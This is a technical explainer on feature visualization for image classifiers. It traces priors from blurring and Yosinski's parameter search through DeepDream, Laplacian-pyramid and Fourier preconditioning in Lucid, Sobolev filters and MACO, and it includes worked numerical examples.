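Blurring removes high frequencies, so it damages real edges along with noise. A sharp edge consists of waves of many frequencies, and without the high ones it becomes a gradual slope. In a long row of zeros followed by ones, a single blur of width 1 changes the values around the edge from (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1) to about (0, 0.06, 0.30, 0.70, 0.94, 1). The largest jump between neighbours falls from 1 to 0.4, and to 0.2 after four blurs. *Feature Visualization* makes the same objection to total variation. The picture for a unit that detects fine fur or thin wires could be misleadingly soft, unless the gradient restores the detail as fast as the prior removes it. Some later methods used filters that preserve edges.

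### Searching 300 combinations

Yosinski and colleagues first increased the strength of each operation separately, starting from zero. Each one helped to some extent, but too much L2 decay made the optimization fail, and too much clipping of either kind made the images harder to interpret. Preliminary experiments suggested that combinations worked better. The researchers generated images with 300 random combinations of settings, looked at the results and kept four that complemented each other:

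| Combination | Blur | Decay per step | Pixels cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | half a pixel wide, every fourth step | none | the faintest 50% |
| Second | none | 0.3 | the faintest 20% |
| Third | one pixel wide, every fourth step | 0.0001 | none |
| Fourth | half a pixel wide, every fourth step | none | the 90% that contribute least |

For the class "gorilla", the first combination showed a sparse set of important regions, the second showed high-frequency patterns, and the third showed low-frequency ones. The high-frequency patterns are unsurprising, since a decay of 0.3 leaves little in the image except the most recent gradients, and no blur smooths them.

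Yosinski and colleagues considered the third combination the best and used it for most of their other images. It has no clipping, and its decay is so weak that 1,000 steps of it would shrink an image by only about a tenth. Blur must therefore have provided most of the regularization. The search supports blurring more clearly than it supports combining all four operations, which none of the selected combinations does.

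The same gorilla unit produced pictures that were sparse or dense, and smooth or finely detailed, depending on which of the four priors was used. Yosinski and colleagues recommended looking at all four pictures together, which is sensible because a feature that appears under several priors is less likely to be an artifact of any one of them.

They reported that a viewer could almost always guess the class from a set of images, but did not describe a formal test with viewers. They also hand-picked many of the published examples, although they released one image for every convolutional channel and put nine images for each unit online.

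Images made with settings chosen by eye can still be informative. One channel in the fifth layer of their network responded most strongly to dogs' faces, and its nine strongest training photographs contained no flowers. But the synthesized images partly showed flowers, and the channel did respond to flowers on a blanket in another picture.

### Were the earlier priors too weak?

Many researchers thought that a classifier could not provide enough information to build a realistic image. A network may identify jaguars by their spots, for example, and not need to learn that they have four legs. Yosinski and colleagues suggested instead that the earlier priors "may simply have been too weak". They argued that a classifier's weights contain considerable "generative" structure, meaning information about how whole objects look, and that a better prior could bring it out.

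Their best evidence was a set of beetle images with coherent structure spanning more than 100 pixels. Blur relates only nearby pixels, and decay and clipping contain no information about shape, so the arrangement of a beetle's parts must have come from the network. The general improvement in the images also supports the claim that earlier priors were too weak, because changing the prior does not change the weights.

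It is less clear how much whole-object structure the weights contain. In Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions, the deepest layers produced nearly the same code for the original photograph as for images with several copies of the animal or its parts at different positions and scales. When a classifier responds so similarly to both, assembling a single animal does little to improve the search's objective. Dosovitskiy and Brox's results show that even the logits still contain information about position. The penalized search may fail to recover the layout because changing it has only a small effect on the code.

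In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues compared class images made for CaffeNet by seven methods side by side. The hand-written priors improved local properties such as smoothness and colour, but objects still tended to appear as scattered fragments, as in the bell pepper example. If this happens because the search can add another fragment more easily than it can assemble a whole object, a stronger blur wouldn't help.

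The survey rated the images from a learned image generator, its authors' own method, as the most natural, and acknowledged that this was subjective. It chose classes based on which images earlier papers had published. The comparison did not isolate the effect of the prior, because the methods could also differ in their objectives, step sizes and number of steps. The survey called for more rigorous ways of evaluating such images, and warned that networks of different depths often need different settings for the best results.

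## DeepDream and the experiments that followed it

The priors of 2014 and 2015 came mostly from academic papers, but two of them, random shifts and multiple scales, came from *Inceptionism*, a blog post by three Google engineers (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015). The post contained no measurements, but it became famous for its pictures, such as one of clouds turning into animals.

### An experiment in Zurich

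Alexander Mordvintsev joined Google in 2014 and worked on keeping spam and pornography out of search results. Google let engineers spend a fifth of their working time on their own projects, and he used his to study image networks. According to Kate Vass Galerie's *The Art and Science of Alexander Mordvintsev*, he had already used AlexNet to make an image for each of 1,000 classes, but these images lacked resolution and detail.

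Mordvintsev told Bailey (2019), in *DeepDream Creator Unveils Very First Images After Three Years*, that he woke from a nightmare one night in May 2015 and, at 2 a.m., tried an idea he had been considering for a while. He wanted a network to increase a photograph's resolution by adding detail. The network added details, he said, "but not the ones I expected".

Miller also drew on interviews for *DeepDream* and dates this to the early hours of 18 May. But "Custard Apple", one of the early pictures Bailey published, is dated 16 May. Custard apple is an ImageNet class, so the picture may have been a class image of the older kind, or the usual date of 18 May may be slightly late.

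Miller traces the idea to an Oxford team that had reconstructed photographs from a network's hidden layers, which matches the work of Mahendran and Vedaldi. Mordvintsev changed the goal from finding an image that reproduced a photograph's activations to finding one that increased them. Miller says Mordvintsev's innovation was to keep the network's connections fixed and let the image change, but the Oxford method had also done that.

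Mordvintsev shared the pictures on an internal Google site, where they spread quickly. The public post followed in June, and a few weeks later KQED's *Inside the Profoundly Creepy Dreams of Google's Neural Net* reported 2,324 comments on it. The three engineers released their code on 1 July, after programmers and artists had asked many questions about how the images were made.

### Two procedures in one post

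The first procedure in "Inceptionism" is activation maximization for a class, such as "banana", starting from random noise. Mordvintsev and colleagues reported that it worked well only if they also constrained the image to have statistics similar to those of natural images, such as correlated neighbouring pixels. The post gives no formula for this constraint. *Feature Visualization* mentions that the group explored Gaussian mixture models as priors for classes. These models can represent data as several bell-shaped clusters, whereas Simonyan's L2 penalty implies only one.

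The second procedure, DeepDream proper, starts from a photograph, and the researcher chooses a layer instead of a class. The program strengthens whatever that layer already responds to in the photograph. If part of a cloud slightly activates neurons that respond to birds, the program changes the cloud to activate them more, and after enough repetitions a detailed bird appears.

A class image shows what activates one known unit, whereas a DeepDream picture combines the responses of all the channels in a layer, so a beak or an eye in it can't be attributed to any particular channel. Mordvintsev and colleagues said only that the picture gives a qualitative sense of how abstract a layer's features are. Lower layers produced strokes and simple ornaments, and higher layers produced whole objects. Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) also distinguishes between showing what individual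 neurons do and showing what is "interesting to the network".

### The objective and its gradient

The released notebook, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, describes the objective as the L2 norm of a layer's activations. It is easier to follow with half the squared norm, which has its peaks in the same places:

$$L(x) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i a_i(x)^2$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, and the sum covers every channel and position in the layer. The derivative of $\tfrac{1}{2}a_i^2$ with respect to $a_i$ is $a_i$, so the signal that backpropagation has to send down from the layer is the layer's own activations. The program needs only one line for this, which copies the activations into the place where Caffe, the software library it uses, stores gradients. At the pixels, the gradient is

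$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = \sum_i a_i \, \frac{\partial a_i}{\partial x}$$

The photograph influences the result by determining how much weight each neuron has in the sum. A neuron with an activation of 4 has four times the weight of one with an activation of 1, and an inactive neuron has none.

The result also depends on the network's weights, which can outweigh the starting image over many steps. Take an image of two pixels and a layer of two linear neurons with filters (2, 0) and (0, 1). For the image (1, 3), the activations are 2 and 3, so the second neuron responds more strongly at first. The gradient is 2 × (2, 0) + 3 × (0, 1) = (4, 3). With a step size of 0.1, the first pixel grows by 40% per step and the second by 10%. The first neuron overtakes the second after two steps, and after ten steps the activations are about 58 and 8. The first neuron would eventually dominate for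 almost any other starting image too.

Mahendran and Vedaldi later formalized the idea as "caricaturization". Their method weights each neuron by its activation in the original photograph and keeps these weights fixed, whereas DeepDream recalculates them at every step. Without their image prior, fixed weights would give activations of 10 and 6 after ten steps in the example. The feedback from DeepDream's recalculation makes the strongest patterns grow much faster.

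Something similar happens when the program runs for a long time. The notebook includes a loop that enlarges each finished picture by about 5% and uses it as the next starting image. After a while the original photograph no longer matters, and some patterns keep returning. The notebook compares them to basins of attraction, regions from which a search always ends in the same place.

One way to get more variety is to send back activations from a second photograph, called a guide, through the network instead of the layer's own. For each position in the current image, the program finds the position in the guide whose channel activations match best, as measured by the dot product, and uses the guide's activations there as the signal. If the guide is a picture of flowers, the new details resemble the flowers.

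### Normalized steps and random shifts

Gradients differ greatly in size between layers, so the program divides each gradient $g$ by the mean absolute value of its entries:

$$x \leftarrow x + 1.5 \, \frac{g}{\mathrm{mean}(|g|)}$$

Each step changes the pixel values by an average of 1.5 brightness levels out of 256, whichever layer the researcher chooses. The program takes ten steps at each image size, so the average change at one size is at most 15 levels. This limit keeps the layout of the photograph visible under the new details. The program also resets any value that leaves the valid range for pixels.

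Before every step, the program shifts the image by a random distance of up to 32 pixels horizontally and vertically, a technique called jitter. Pixels that leave at one edge reappear at the opposite edge. After the step, the program shifts the image back.

Jitter counteracts the checkerboard patterns that strides and pooling produce in the gradient. In the earlier row of seven pixels, the gradient alternated between 1 and 2 in the interior because the filter used every second pixel twice. Shifting the row by one pixel swaps the 1s and 2s, so averaging over both alignments gives every interior pixel 1.5, which removes the pattern. In GoogLeNet's middle layers, neighbouring positions in the grid are 16 pixels apart, so shifts of up to 32 pixels in either direction cover every alignment.

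With jitter, the search approximately maximizes the average activation over all the shifted versions of the image over many steps. This favors patterns such as a dog's face, which excites the layer almost anywhere, over patterns that excite it only when they line up exactly with the network's grid. Unlike blur, jitter does not penalize edges simply for being sharp. In a comparison by eye on one AlexNet class, "tree frog", Mahendran and Vedaldi found that jitter produced larger and crisper structures.

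Jitter has little effect on a fine pattern that activates the layer however the image is shifted. If part of the noise consists of faint features that help classify photographs, as Ilyas and colleagues argued, jitter won't remove that part.

### Octaves

The notebook applies the search at four sizes, which it calls octaves, each 1.4 times as large as the one before. A photograph 1,024 pixels wide is first reduced to widths of 731, 522 and 373 pixels. The program then works upward from the smallest:

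1. It takes ten steps on the smallest version of the photograph.
2. It subtracts the unaltered photograph at that size, which leaves only the new details.
3. It enlarges these details to the next size and adds them to the photograph at that size.
4. It takes ten more steps and repeats the process until it reaches full size.

Keeping the details separate means that the final picture contains the photograph at its original sharpness, and only the additions have gone through enlargement.

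A convolutional network's filters have a fixed size in pixels, which limits the range of feature sizes it can detect. A head 100 pixels wide in the smallest version of the image becomes about 275 pixels wide in the final picture, larger than the network might produce at full size alone. Later octaves add smaller features on top, which is why many DeepDream pictures contain animals inside animals.

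Enlarging the image also lowers the frequencies of its patterns. The finest possible stripes at the smallest size repeat every 2 pixels, but at full size those stripes repeat about every 5.5 pixels. Patterns added early therefore end up coarse, and later steps start from an image that already contains coarse structure. The last ten steps can still add fine patterns, so using multiple scales favors low frequencies but does not exclude high ones.

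### Why animals fill the images

The standard DeepDream network was a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, and about 12% of the 1,000 competition classes are breeds of dog. *Why DeepDream Dreams of Doggies* (2020) explains that the organizers added the breeds in 2012 to test fine-grained classification, which requires telling very similar things apart and could as easily have been tested with types of car.

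The dog breeds seem to take up a similar share of a network's units. *Peeking inside Convnets* (2016), a blog post by Audun Øygard, reports that about 50 of the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of VGG-S, a smaller network, had dog-related visualizations, while only one was clearly about cats. The channels were classified by eye, but the difference is large.

ImageNet also has many classes of household objects, but these seldom appear in DeepDream pictures, so frequency in the training data can't be the whole explanation for the animals. "Why DeepDream Dreams of Doggies" suggests that animals share parts such as eyes and beaks, whereas an umbrella and a saxophone have little in common. On this account, an eye detector serves many classes and can partially match almost any round spot.

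Mordvintsev and colleagues also ran the same kind of search on a GoogLeNet trained on MIT's Places dataset of scene photographs. It produced buildings and landscapes, even when the search started from noise. This is the best evidence that the animals come from the training data, because the network's design was the same and the change in subject matter must have come from what it had learned.

### Dumbbells with arms

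"Inceptionism" also contains an early example of using synthesized images to look for a flaw in a network. All four images for the class "dumbbell" showed dumbbells, but with parts of muscular arms attached. Mordvintsev and colleagues concluded that the network had "failed to completely distill the essence of a dumbbell". They thought the network might never have been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

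The images are good evidence that the network associates arms with dumbbells. The images started as noise, and the constraint on their general statistics contained no information about arms, so the arms must have come from the network's weights. The arms also appeared in all four images, which strengthens the evidence.

The evidence for a flaw is weaker. An arm may raise the class's score without being necessary, so the network might still recognize a dumbbell lying on the floor. Mordvintsev and colleagues did not report testing the network on such photographs or counting the training photographs that included arms. Nor did they say how many classes they had examined before choosing this one. Covering the arm in real photographs, as Zeiler and Fergus had done with other objects, would have shown whether the classification depended on it. The post suggested that visualization could help correct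 such training mishaps but did not describe a correction.

The dumbbell images are better understood as suggesting a hypothesis, that the network associates dumbbells with people lifting them. This is still useful, since accuracy on test photographs would not have revealed the association if those photographs also showed people lifting weights.

### Blurring less as the search proceeds

Programmers and artists began modifying the code within weeks. Øygard combined it with changes by the artist Kyle McDonald to make images of GoogLeNet's classes. By August 2015, when he published the post *Drawing with GoogLeNet*, he had covered all 1,000 classes. The post also showed mixtures of classes, such as a gorilla with a French horn, which he noted were the best of several attempts.

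"Feature Visualization" credits Øygard with introducing gradient blurring, which smooths each gradient before adding it to the image. But in "Peeking inside Convnets", he describes blurring the image itself between steps, which he calls equivalent to a smoothness prior. Yosinski and colleagues also blurred the image, but Øygard gradually reduces the width of the blur.

The schedule addresses the main drawback of blur, the loss of legitimate detail. A blur 3 pixels wide reduces a wave that repeats every 10 pixels to about 17% of its strength, so only coarse shapes survive early in the search. Once the width has fallen to half a pixel, the same wave keeps 95% of its strength at every step, and the search can add finer structure to those shapes.

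ReLUs pass no gradient when a unit is inactive, which is common when the starting image is blank. Øygard therefore also replaced them with leaky ReLUs, which let a small fraction of each negative value through, and found no significant effect on the network's predictions.

Many of the resulting images for VGG-S were easy to interpret, but some became clear only next to real photographs. One of these was for a unit that responded to out-of-focus backgrounds. Images for deeper networks were worse. In GoogLeNet, the centre of an image usually seemed to represent the unit well, while the edges filled with random detail. Øygard tentatively suggested that each layer discards information such as pose, and that a search working back through many layers has to fill in that information again at each one, in ways that don't fit together. He did not test this, and VGG-S differs from GoogLeNet in more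 than depth.

### Smoothing that keeps edges

Mike Tyka, one of the three engineers behind "Inceptionism", replaced ordinary blur with a bilateral filter in *Class visualization with bilateral filters* (2016). He credited Øygard and McDonald as among the first to use filters as priors for class images. A bilateral filter averages each pixel with its neighbours, but gives less weight to neighbours with very different values. In its standard form, the weight of pixel $j$ in the new value of pixel $i$ is proportional to

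$$\exp\!\left( -\frac{d_{ij}^2}{2\sigma_s^2} \right) \exp\!\left( -\frac{(x_i - x_j)^2}{2\sigma_r^2} \right)$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the pixels, $\sigma_s$ is the width of the blur and $\sigma_r$ sets how large a difference in value counts as an edge.

With σᵣ = 0.1, two neighbours that differ by 0.05 have a second factor of 0.88, so the filter averages them almost as a normal blur would. Across an edge from 0 to 1, the factor is e⁻⁵⁰, which is practically zero, so the filter leaves the row (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1) unchanged, whereas a single Gaussian blur turned it into a slope.

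However, the bilateral filter identifies edges only by their contrast. A checkerboard of 0s and 1s would also pass through unchanged, because each pixel would be averaged only with pixels of the same colour. The filter therefore has to remove noise while it is still faint, before the search amplifies it.

Tyka showed images generated from GoogLeNet for seven classes, including a tarantula, a pelican and an artichoke, but did not compare the filter with others. "Feature Visualization" describes the filter as a slight improvement on blurring.

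### From the image to the gradient

All these filters remove fine detail after the search has added it. In 2016, Mordvintsev took a different approach in the notebook *DeepDreaming with TensorFlow*, which builds up the method in stages for a single GoogLeNet channel. The first stage is plain gradient ascent from a grey image with a little noise. The second adds octaves and random shifts. Mordvintsev found the result better but still mostly high-frequency, so the two priors from "Inceptionism" were not enough by themselves.

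He considered adding a smoothness prior, which would suppress the high frequencies until the low ones caught up, but this would take more steps. He asked why not "just boost lower frequencies of the gradient instead".

His method, Laplacian pyramid gradient normalization, first separates the gradient into frequency bands. The program blurs the gradient and halves its width and height, then enlarges the result and subtracts it from the original to get the finest band. The program repeats this on the reduced version until it has four bands and a small remainder. It divides each of these five parts by its root mean square, the typical size of its values, and adds the parts back together.

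If the typical values were 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 from finest to coarsest, all five would become 1, making the coarsest part 16 times stronger relative to the finest. This counteracts the bias toward fine detail whatever its cause, because the program measures the imbalance again at every step.

Giving every band equal strength also happens to give each step roughly the spectrum of a natural image. Each band covers frequencies about twice as high as the next coarser one, so it contains about four times as many waves. In a photograph whose power falls as $1/f^2$, each of those waves has about a quarter of the power, so the total power per band stays the same.

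Mordvintsev obtained smooth, colourful images with only ten steps per octave, in a few seconds on a graphics processor. One drawback of the method is that it amplifies a weak band even if the band is mostly noise. Random shifts probably help here, because noise that changes from step to step tends to cancel.

Fine detail accumulates if the program blurs only the gradient, but not if it blurs the image after each step. In the earlier example with a coarse and a fine wave, blurring the image kept the fine wave at 0.7% of a single step's contribution, however long the search ran. With only the gradient blurred, the fine wave gains 0.7% of a step's contribution every time, so after 100 steps it has reached about 70% of one step's contribution and is still growing. The coarse wave has reached about 95 steps' worth by then.

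Filtering the image permanently limits detail, whereas filtering the gradient only delays its appearance. If a unit responds to fine fur, the fur can still appear when the gradient is filtered, but so can noise that the gradient consistently reinforces. Filtering the gradient also avoids softening the starting photograph, as repeated blurring of the image would. "Feature Visualization" questions whether modifying the gradient counts as a prior, and its own 2017 method grew out of treating that modification as a change of coordinates.

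## Preconditioning and the method of 2017

By 2017, most notable papers on feature visualization had each introduced their own prior. *Feature Visualization* ranked these priors by strength, then presented preconditioning, which doesn't fit easily on that scale.

At the weak end of the scale, the search has no prior and produces adversarial noise. At the strong end, researchers look through a dataset for photographs that activate the unit instead of synthesizing an image. Three families of prior lie between these extremes. Frequency penalization includes total variation, blur and the bilateral filter. Transformation robustness includes jitter and random rotation or rescaling. Learned priors are the strongest of the three because they use a model trained on real images to keep the search to realistic images.

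With a weak prior, the network mostly determines the image, even when the result is far from anything in a photograph. A strong prior gives realistic images but can add misleading correlations. For example, if a unit detects only a jaguar's spots, a learned prior might add the rest of the animal because the spots rarely appear alone in its training data.

Methods that smooth the gradient, such as Mordvintsev's Laplacian pyramid normalization, are hard to place on this scale because they delay high frequencies without excluding them. According to the article's credits, Mordvintsev discovered how strongly such normalization affects the images, and Olah then reinterpreted it as gradient ascent in a different set of coordinates. Optimization researchers call this preconditioning.

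### The same objective in different coordinates

Blurring the image after each step changes the objective of the search. Baust, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) treat the blur as equivalent to a penalty on the squared differences between neighbouring pixels in *Understanding Regularization to Visualize Convolutional Neural Networks*. The image that scores best on activation and penalty combined is then no longer the one with the highest activation.

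Blurring the gradient leaves the score alone. To see why, write the image as $x = Sz$, where $S$ is a fixed, invertible matrix and the search adjusts the parameters $z$ instead of the pixels. If $g$ is the gradient at the pixels, the gradient with respect to $z$ is $S^\top g$. A step of size $\epsilon$ in $z$ therefore changes the image by

$$\Delta x = \epsilon \, S S^\top g$$

If $S$ is a Gaussian blur 0.7 pixels wide, $SS^\top$ is a blur about 1 pixel wide, and ordinary gradient ascent on $z$ changes the pixels exactly as ascent with a gradient blurred by $SS^\top$ would. Because $S$ is invertible, $S^\top g$ is zero only where $g$ is zero. The local maxima are the same images as before, but ascent takes a different path to them.

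The earlier two-pixel score, $3x_1 + 4x_2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1^2 + x_2^2)$, peaks at (6, 8), and plain ascent with a step size of 1 halves the remaining distance at every step. If we set $x_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}z_2$ and ascend in $z_2$ instead, the second pixel moves a quarter as fast. After ten steps from a blank image, the search has reached about (5.99, 5.90). It would still converge to (6, 8), but stopping after ten steps leaves the second pixel's value too low. Preconditioning can therefore act like a prior when the search stops early, even if it doesn't change where the search converges.

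### Fourier coordinates

*Feature Visualization* recommends, as a first guess, coordinates in which real data are uncorrelated and have equal variance (whitened). Pixels are a poor choice because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. Fourier coefficients are better because they are uncorrelated with one another if the correlation between two pixels depends only on their relative position.

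The waves still differ greatly in size. The power of photographs falls roughly as $1/f^2$, so the amplitude falls as $1/f$, and the parameterization builds this in:

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(s \cdot z), \qquad s(f) = \frac{1}{f}$$

Here $z$ contains one complex number for each wave, $s$ scales each number, and the inverse Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ adds the waves up into an image. If all the entries of $z$ are random and of similar size, the image has roughly the spectrum of a photograph.

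Let $f$ be the number of cycles across the image, so that the finest vertical stripes in an image 128 pixels wide have a frequency of 64. The gradient is multiplied by $s$ when it passes back to $z$, and the change in $z$ is multiplied by $s$ again when it passes forward to the image. A plain gradient step therefore changes each wave in proportion to $s^2$, and for equal gradients the wave of frequency 1 changes 64², or 4,096, times as much as the wave of frequency 64. If the gradient contained 17 times as much of the fine wave, as in Yosinski's account of the noise, the coarse wave would still grow about 240 times as fast.

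The Adam optimizer changes this ratio. It divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the gradient's typical recent size, so a parameter with a steady gradient moves by about the learning rate at every step, whatever the gradient's size. One factor of $s$ cancels, and the ratio between the two waves becomes about 64, which gives each step roughly the spectrum of a natural image.

Adam also makes the choice of coordinates matter more. Under plain gradient ascent, a Fourier transform without the scale $s$ would affect only the step size, because it just rotates the coordinates. But Adam scales the step in each coordinate separately. On pixels, it tends to move them all by similar amounts, much like the step Goodfellow and colleagues based on the signs of the gradient. *Feature Visualization* compares three directions of steepest ascent for one objective. The direction found by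 limiting the largest change to any pixel contains more high frequencies than the ordinary gradient, and the direction found in decorrelated coordinates contains fewer.

The article's authors released their code as a library called Lucid. A programmer using the name ryanholbrook (2021), in *Optimization Visualization*, published a compact adaptation that shows the details. It measures frequency in cycles per pixel and sets

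$$s(f) = \frac{1}{\max\bigl(f, \; 1/\max(w, h)\bigr)}$$

for an image of width $w$ and height $h$, apart from a constant factor. The lower limit on $f$ avoids dividing by zero for the average brightness, which has a frequency of zero. The search starts from small random values of $z$, which produce a faint, cloudy pattern on a grey image.

### Decorrelating the colours

The Fourier transform handles red, green and blue separately, so the correlations between the colours remain. A bright pixel usually has high values for all three. Olah and colleagues measured these correlations in the training photographs and removed them with a Cholesky decomposition, which finds a lower-triangular matrix $L$ such that

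$$L L^\top = C$$

where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the colours. The search adjusts three uncorrelated parameters for each wave, and multiplying them by $L$ gives red, green and blue values that vary together as they do in photographs.

The code contains a matrix $M$ with one column for each of the three parameters. The first column adds 0.26 to red and 0.27 to both green and blue, which makes the image brighter or darker. The second adds 0.09 to red and subtracts 0.09 from blue, which shifts the balance between them. The third subtracts 0.05 from green and adds 0.03 to blue and 0.02 to red, which shifts the image between green and magenta. Multiplying $M$ by its transpose gives a correlation of about 0.91 between green and each of the other two channels, and 0.79 between red and blue.

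Suppose the gradient at some pixel points only toward more red. A plain step in the new coordinates changes the colours in proportion to $MM^\top g$, so it also raises green by 91% as much as red and blue by 82% as much. Most of the change is therefore in brightness. Strong colours can still develop, but only if the gradient consistently points toward them.

$M$ isn't triangular, so it can't be the Cholesky factor that the article describes. A programmer noticed this in a Stack Overflow question, *how to calculate correlation of colours in a dataset*. The variable's name suggests a singular value decomposition, another way of factoring a matrix. The choice of factor doesn't affect plain gradient ascent, since every factor of $C$ gives the same step $Cg$, but it can change the image with Adam, which rescales each column's parameter separately.

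Finally, a sigmoid function maps every colour value to the range from 0 to 1. This step goes beyond preconditioning because, like the earlier limits on the norm, it excludes some images.

### The published recipe

Unless they noted otherwise, Olah and colleagues made the article's images with 2,560 steps of Adam at a learning rate of 0.05, in Fourier coordinates with decorrelated colours. At every step, the program transformed the image before passing it to the network:

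1. It padded the image by 16 pixels.
2. It shifted the image randomly by up to 16 pixels.
3. It rescaled the image by a random factor of 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05.
4. It rotated the image by a random whole number of degrees, from −5 to 5.
5. It shifted the image again by up to 8 pixels.
6. It cropped the padding.

The padding prevents artifacts at the edges. The shifts vary the image's alignment with the network's strides and pooling, as DeepDream's jitter did. Together, the shifts can move the image by up to about 24 pixels, more than the 16 pixels between neighbouring positions in GoogLeNet's middle layers.

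Rotation and rescaling also disturb patterns that survive any shift. Rotating the image by 5° moves a point that is 100 pixels from the centre by almost 9 pixels, and enlarging the image by 5% moves that point by 5 pixels. Points nearer the centre move less, so no single shift could undo the change. A displacement of a few pixels can turn a fine stripe from bright to dark but barely affects a shape 50 pixels wide.

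The transformations also work well with Adam. If a fine pattern raises the activation in one position and lowers it in another, its gradient keeps changing sign. Adam's running average of the gradient then stays near zero, so the corresponding parameters hardly change.

Lucid includes a notebook that reproduces the article's comparisons for channel 452 of one of GoogLeNet's middle layers. It saves images after 1, 32, 128, 256 and 2,048 steps, first without a prior, then with a combination of penalties, with random transformations, and with decorrelated coordinates plus transformations. The comparison doesn't isolate each component. The notebook turns off the Fourier and colour coordinates for the runs with no prior and with penalties, but not for the run that tests transformations, so the coordinates may account for part of that run's quality.

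*Feature Visualization* judged that the decorrelated images looked much better and developed faster, and that adding transformations improved them further. It acknowledged that the methods were difficult to compare fairly because each needs its own settings.

The method was reliable enough to make an image for every channel in GoogLeNet. Google announced the article in a blog post, also called *Feature Visualization*, which describes a progression from edges to textures, patterns, parts and finally objects. The article added ways to blend two neurons' images and a term that makes several images of one unit differ.

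Lucid's tutorial describes the library as "a kind of spiritual successor to DeepDream". Version 0.3 gave users a common interface to 27 vision models. The project is now archived, and ecosyste.ms, an index of software repositories, dates its last update to February 2023. Lucent, a version of Lucid for the PyTorch library, reuses Lucid's frequency calculation, so the method is still available.

### A faster search or a different optimum

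Olah and colleagues left open whether preconditioning only speeds up the search or leads it to a different local maximum. If it only speeds up the search, plain gradient ascent would produce the same image given enough time.

"Feature Visualization" gives some evidence for each possibility. Plain gradient ascent kept improving as the number of steps increased exponentially, which suggested that it was moving very slowly toward a good image. But with all other priors turned off, preconditioning seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns, which suggested that it influenced which image the ascent reached.

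Mathematically, both are possible. The two-pixel score above has a single peak, so preconditioning can only change the speed. Take instead an image with a coarse wave of amplitude $c$ and a fine wave of amplitude $d$, and the score

$$c^2 + d^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(c^4 + d^4) - 2c^2 d^2$$

The last term makes the two waves compete. A purely coarse image, (1, 0), and a purely fine one, (0, 1), are both local maxima with a score of ½. From a start at (0.1, 0.12), plain gradient ascent with small steps ends at the fine image, because the fine wave starts slightly stronger and stays stronger. If the fine wave's amplitude changes a quarter as fast, the coarse wave overtakes it and the ascent ends at the coarse image. The score and its peaks have not changed, but the starting point is now in the coarse image's basin of attraction.

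*Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018), a follow-up in the same journal, lists both effects among four reasons why the choice of parameters matters. It demonstrates selection with two variables that can each settle at 1 or −1. When the variables are independent, they are as likely to disagree as to agree. When they share a parameter, the basins where they agree become larger. The paper uses shared parameters to align a series of images that gradually changes from one neuron's preferred pattern to another's, so that an eye, for example, stays in the same place throughout.

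The paper also applies Fourier coordinates to style transfer, which combines the content of one picture with the style of another. Style transfer had worked well almost exclusively with VGG networks, but in Fourier coordinates it gave attractive results with a network that had otherwise failed. This shows that the benefit isn't limited to activation maximization, but not whether it comes from faster optimization or from a change in which image the optimization reaches. The implementation also used random transformations, which many earlier ones did not.

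Baust and colleagues tested the choice of filter more directly. They proposed Sobolev filters, which come from a definition of distance between images that also counts differences in slope. A Sobolev filter multiplies a wave of $f$ cycles per pixel in the gradient by

$$\frac{1}{1 + 4\pi^2 \gamma f^2}$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength. At high frequencies this falls as $1/f^2$, exactly as a plain gradient step does in the 2017 coordinates. A Gaussian blur falls much faster. With $\gamma = 1$, the Sobolev filter keeps about 9% of the finest stripes, compared with less than 1% for a Gaussian blur 1 pixel wide.

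For the class "king crab" in VGG19, a 19-layer network, Sobolev filters gave crisper images than Gaussian ones. Filtering only the gradient produced fine details. Filtering the image, or both the image and the gradient, produced coarse and fine structures, and some of these images included people holding the crab, as many of the training photographs do.

Baust and colleagues also reconstructed 1,000 photographs from the codes of one network and asked how often a second network would recognize the results:

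| Prior | VGG19 reconstructions, classified by DenseNet121 | DenseNet121 reconstructions, classified by VGG19 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 44.0% | 5.9% |
| Sobolev filter on the gradient | 43.5% | 4.5% |
| Sobolev filter on both gradient and image | 13.8% | 10.4% |

Filtering the gradient did about as well as total variation for VGG19. Neither worked well for the much deeper DenseNet121, where filtering the image as well as the gradient roughly doubled the recognition rate. But these searches ran for only 300 steps, and those for the crab images ran for only 160. After so few steps, a slow search that would eventually have succeeded looks the same as one heading for a different maximum.

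A longer search is a better test, and a recent one suggests the clean images can be temporary. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, maximized features in a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. They divided each wave in the gradient by its frequency and also used transformations and penalties. With learning rates of 0.05 and 0.1, the images were clear after 100 steps, but high-frequency artifacts returned after 1,000 to 2,000.

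In this case, preconditioning apparently delayed the noise, and stopping early kept it out of the image. If preconditioning had led the search to a clean maximum, the image should have stayed clean as the search continued. The result may not carry over to GoogLeNet, since Szokalski and Modrzejewski started from a generated picture that already resembled the feature. Without that picture, their searches ended in noise.

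The small examples show that preconditioning can change which maximum a search reaches, but none of these experiments ran the same search to convergence with and without preconditioning. In practice, the number of steps is part of the prior, so any description of the method should include it.

### Keeping the magnitudes fixed

The recipe became less effective as networks grew deeper. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) tested it on a vision transformer (ViT), which divides an image into patches and lets information pass between any two of them. They generated ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and averaged the spectra. The images had far more energy at high frequencies than photographs do, so slowing the high frequencies was no longer enough to keep them out. Fel and colleagues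 had not observed this excess with older networks such as VGG.

Their method, MACO, rules out the excess energy completely. Each complex coefficient has a magnitude $r$, which gives the strength of the wave, and a phase $\varphi$, which gives the position of its crests. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over natural images and optimizes only the phases:

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\bigl(r \, e^{i\varphi}\bigr)$$

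Fixing the magnitudes and optimizing only the phases halves the number of parameters. Fel and colleagues justified the choice with experiments on human vision, which indicate that people recognize objects mainly by phase. The magnitudes alone depict nothing, because an edge appears where the crests of many waves line up, and that depends on their phases.

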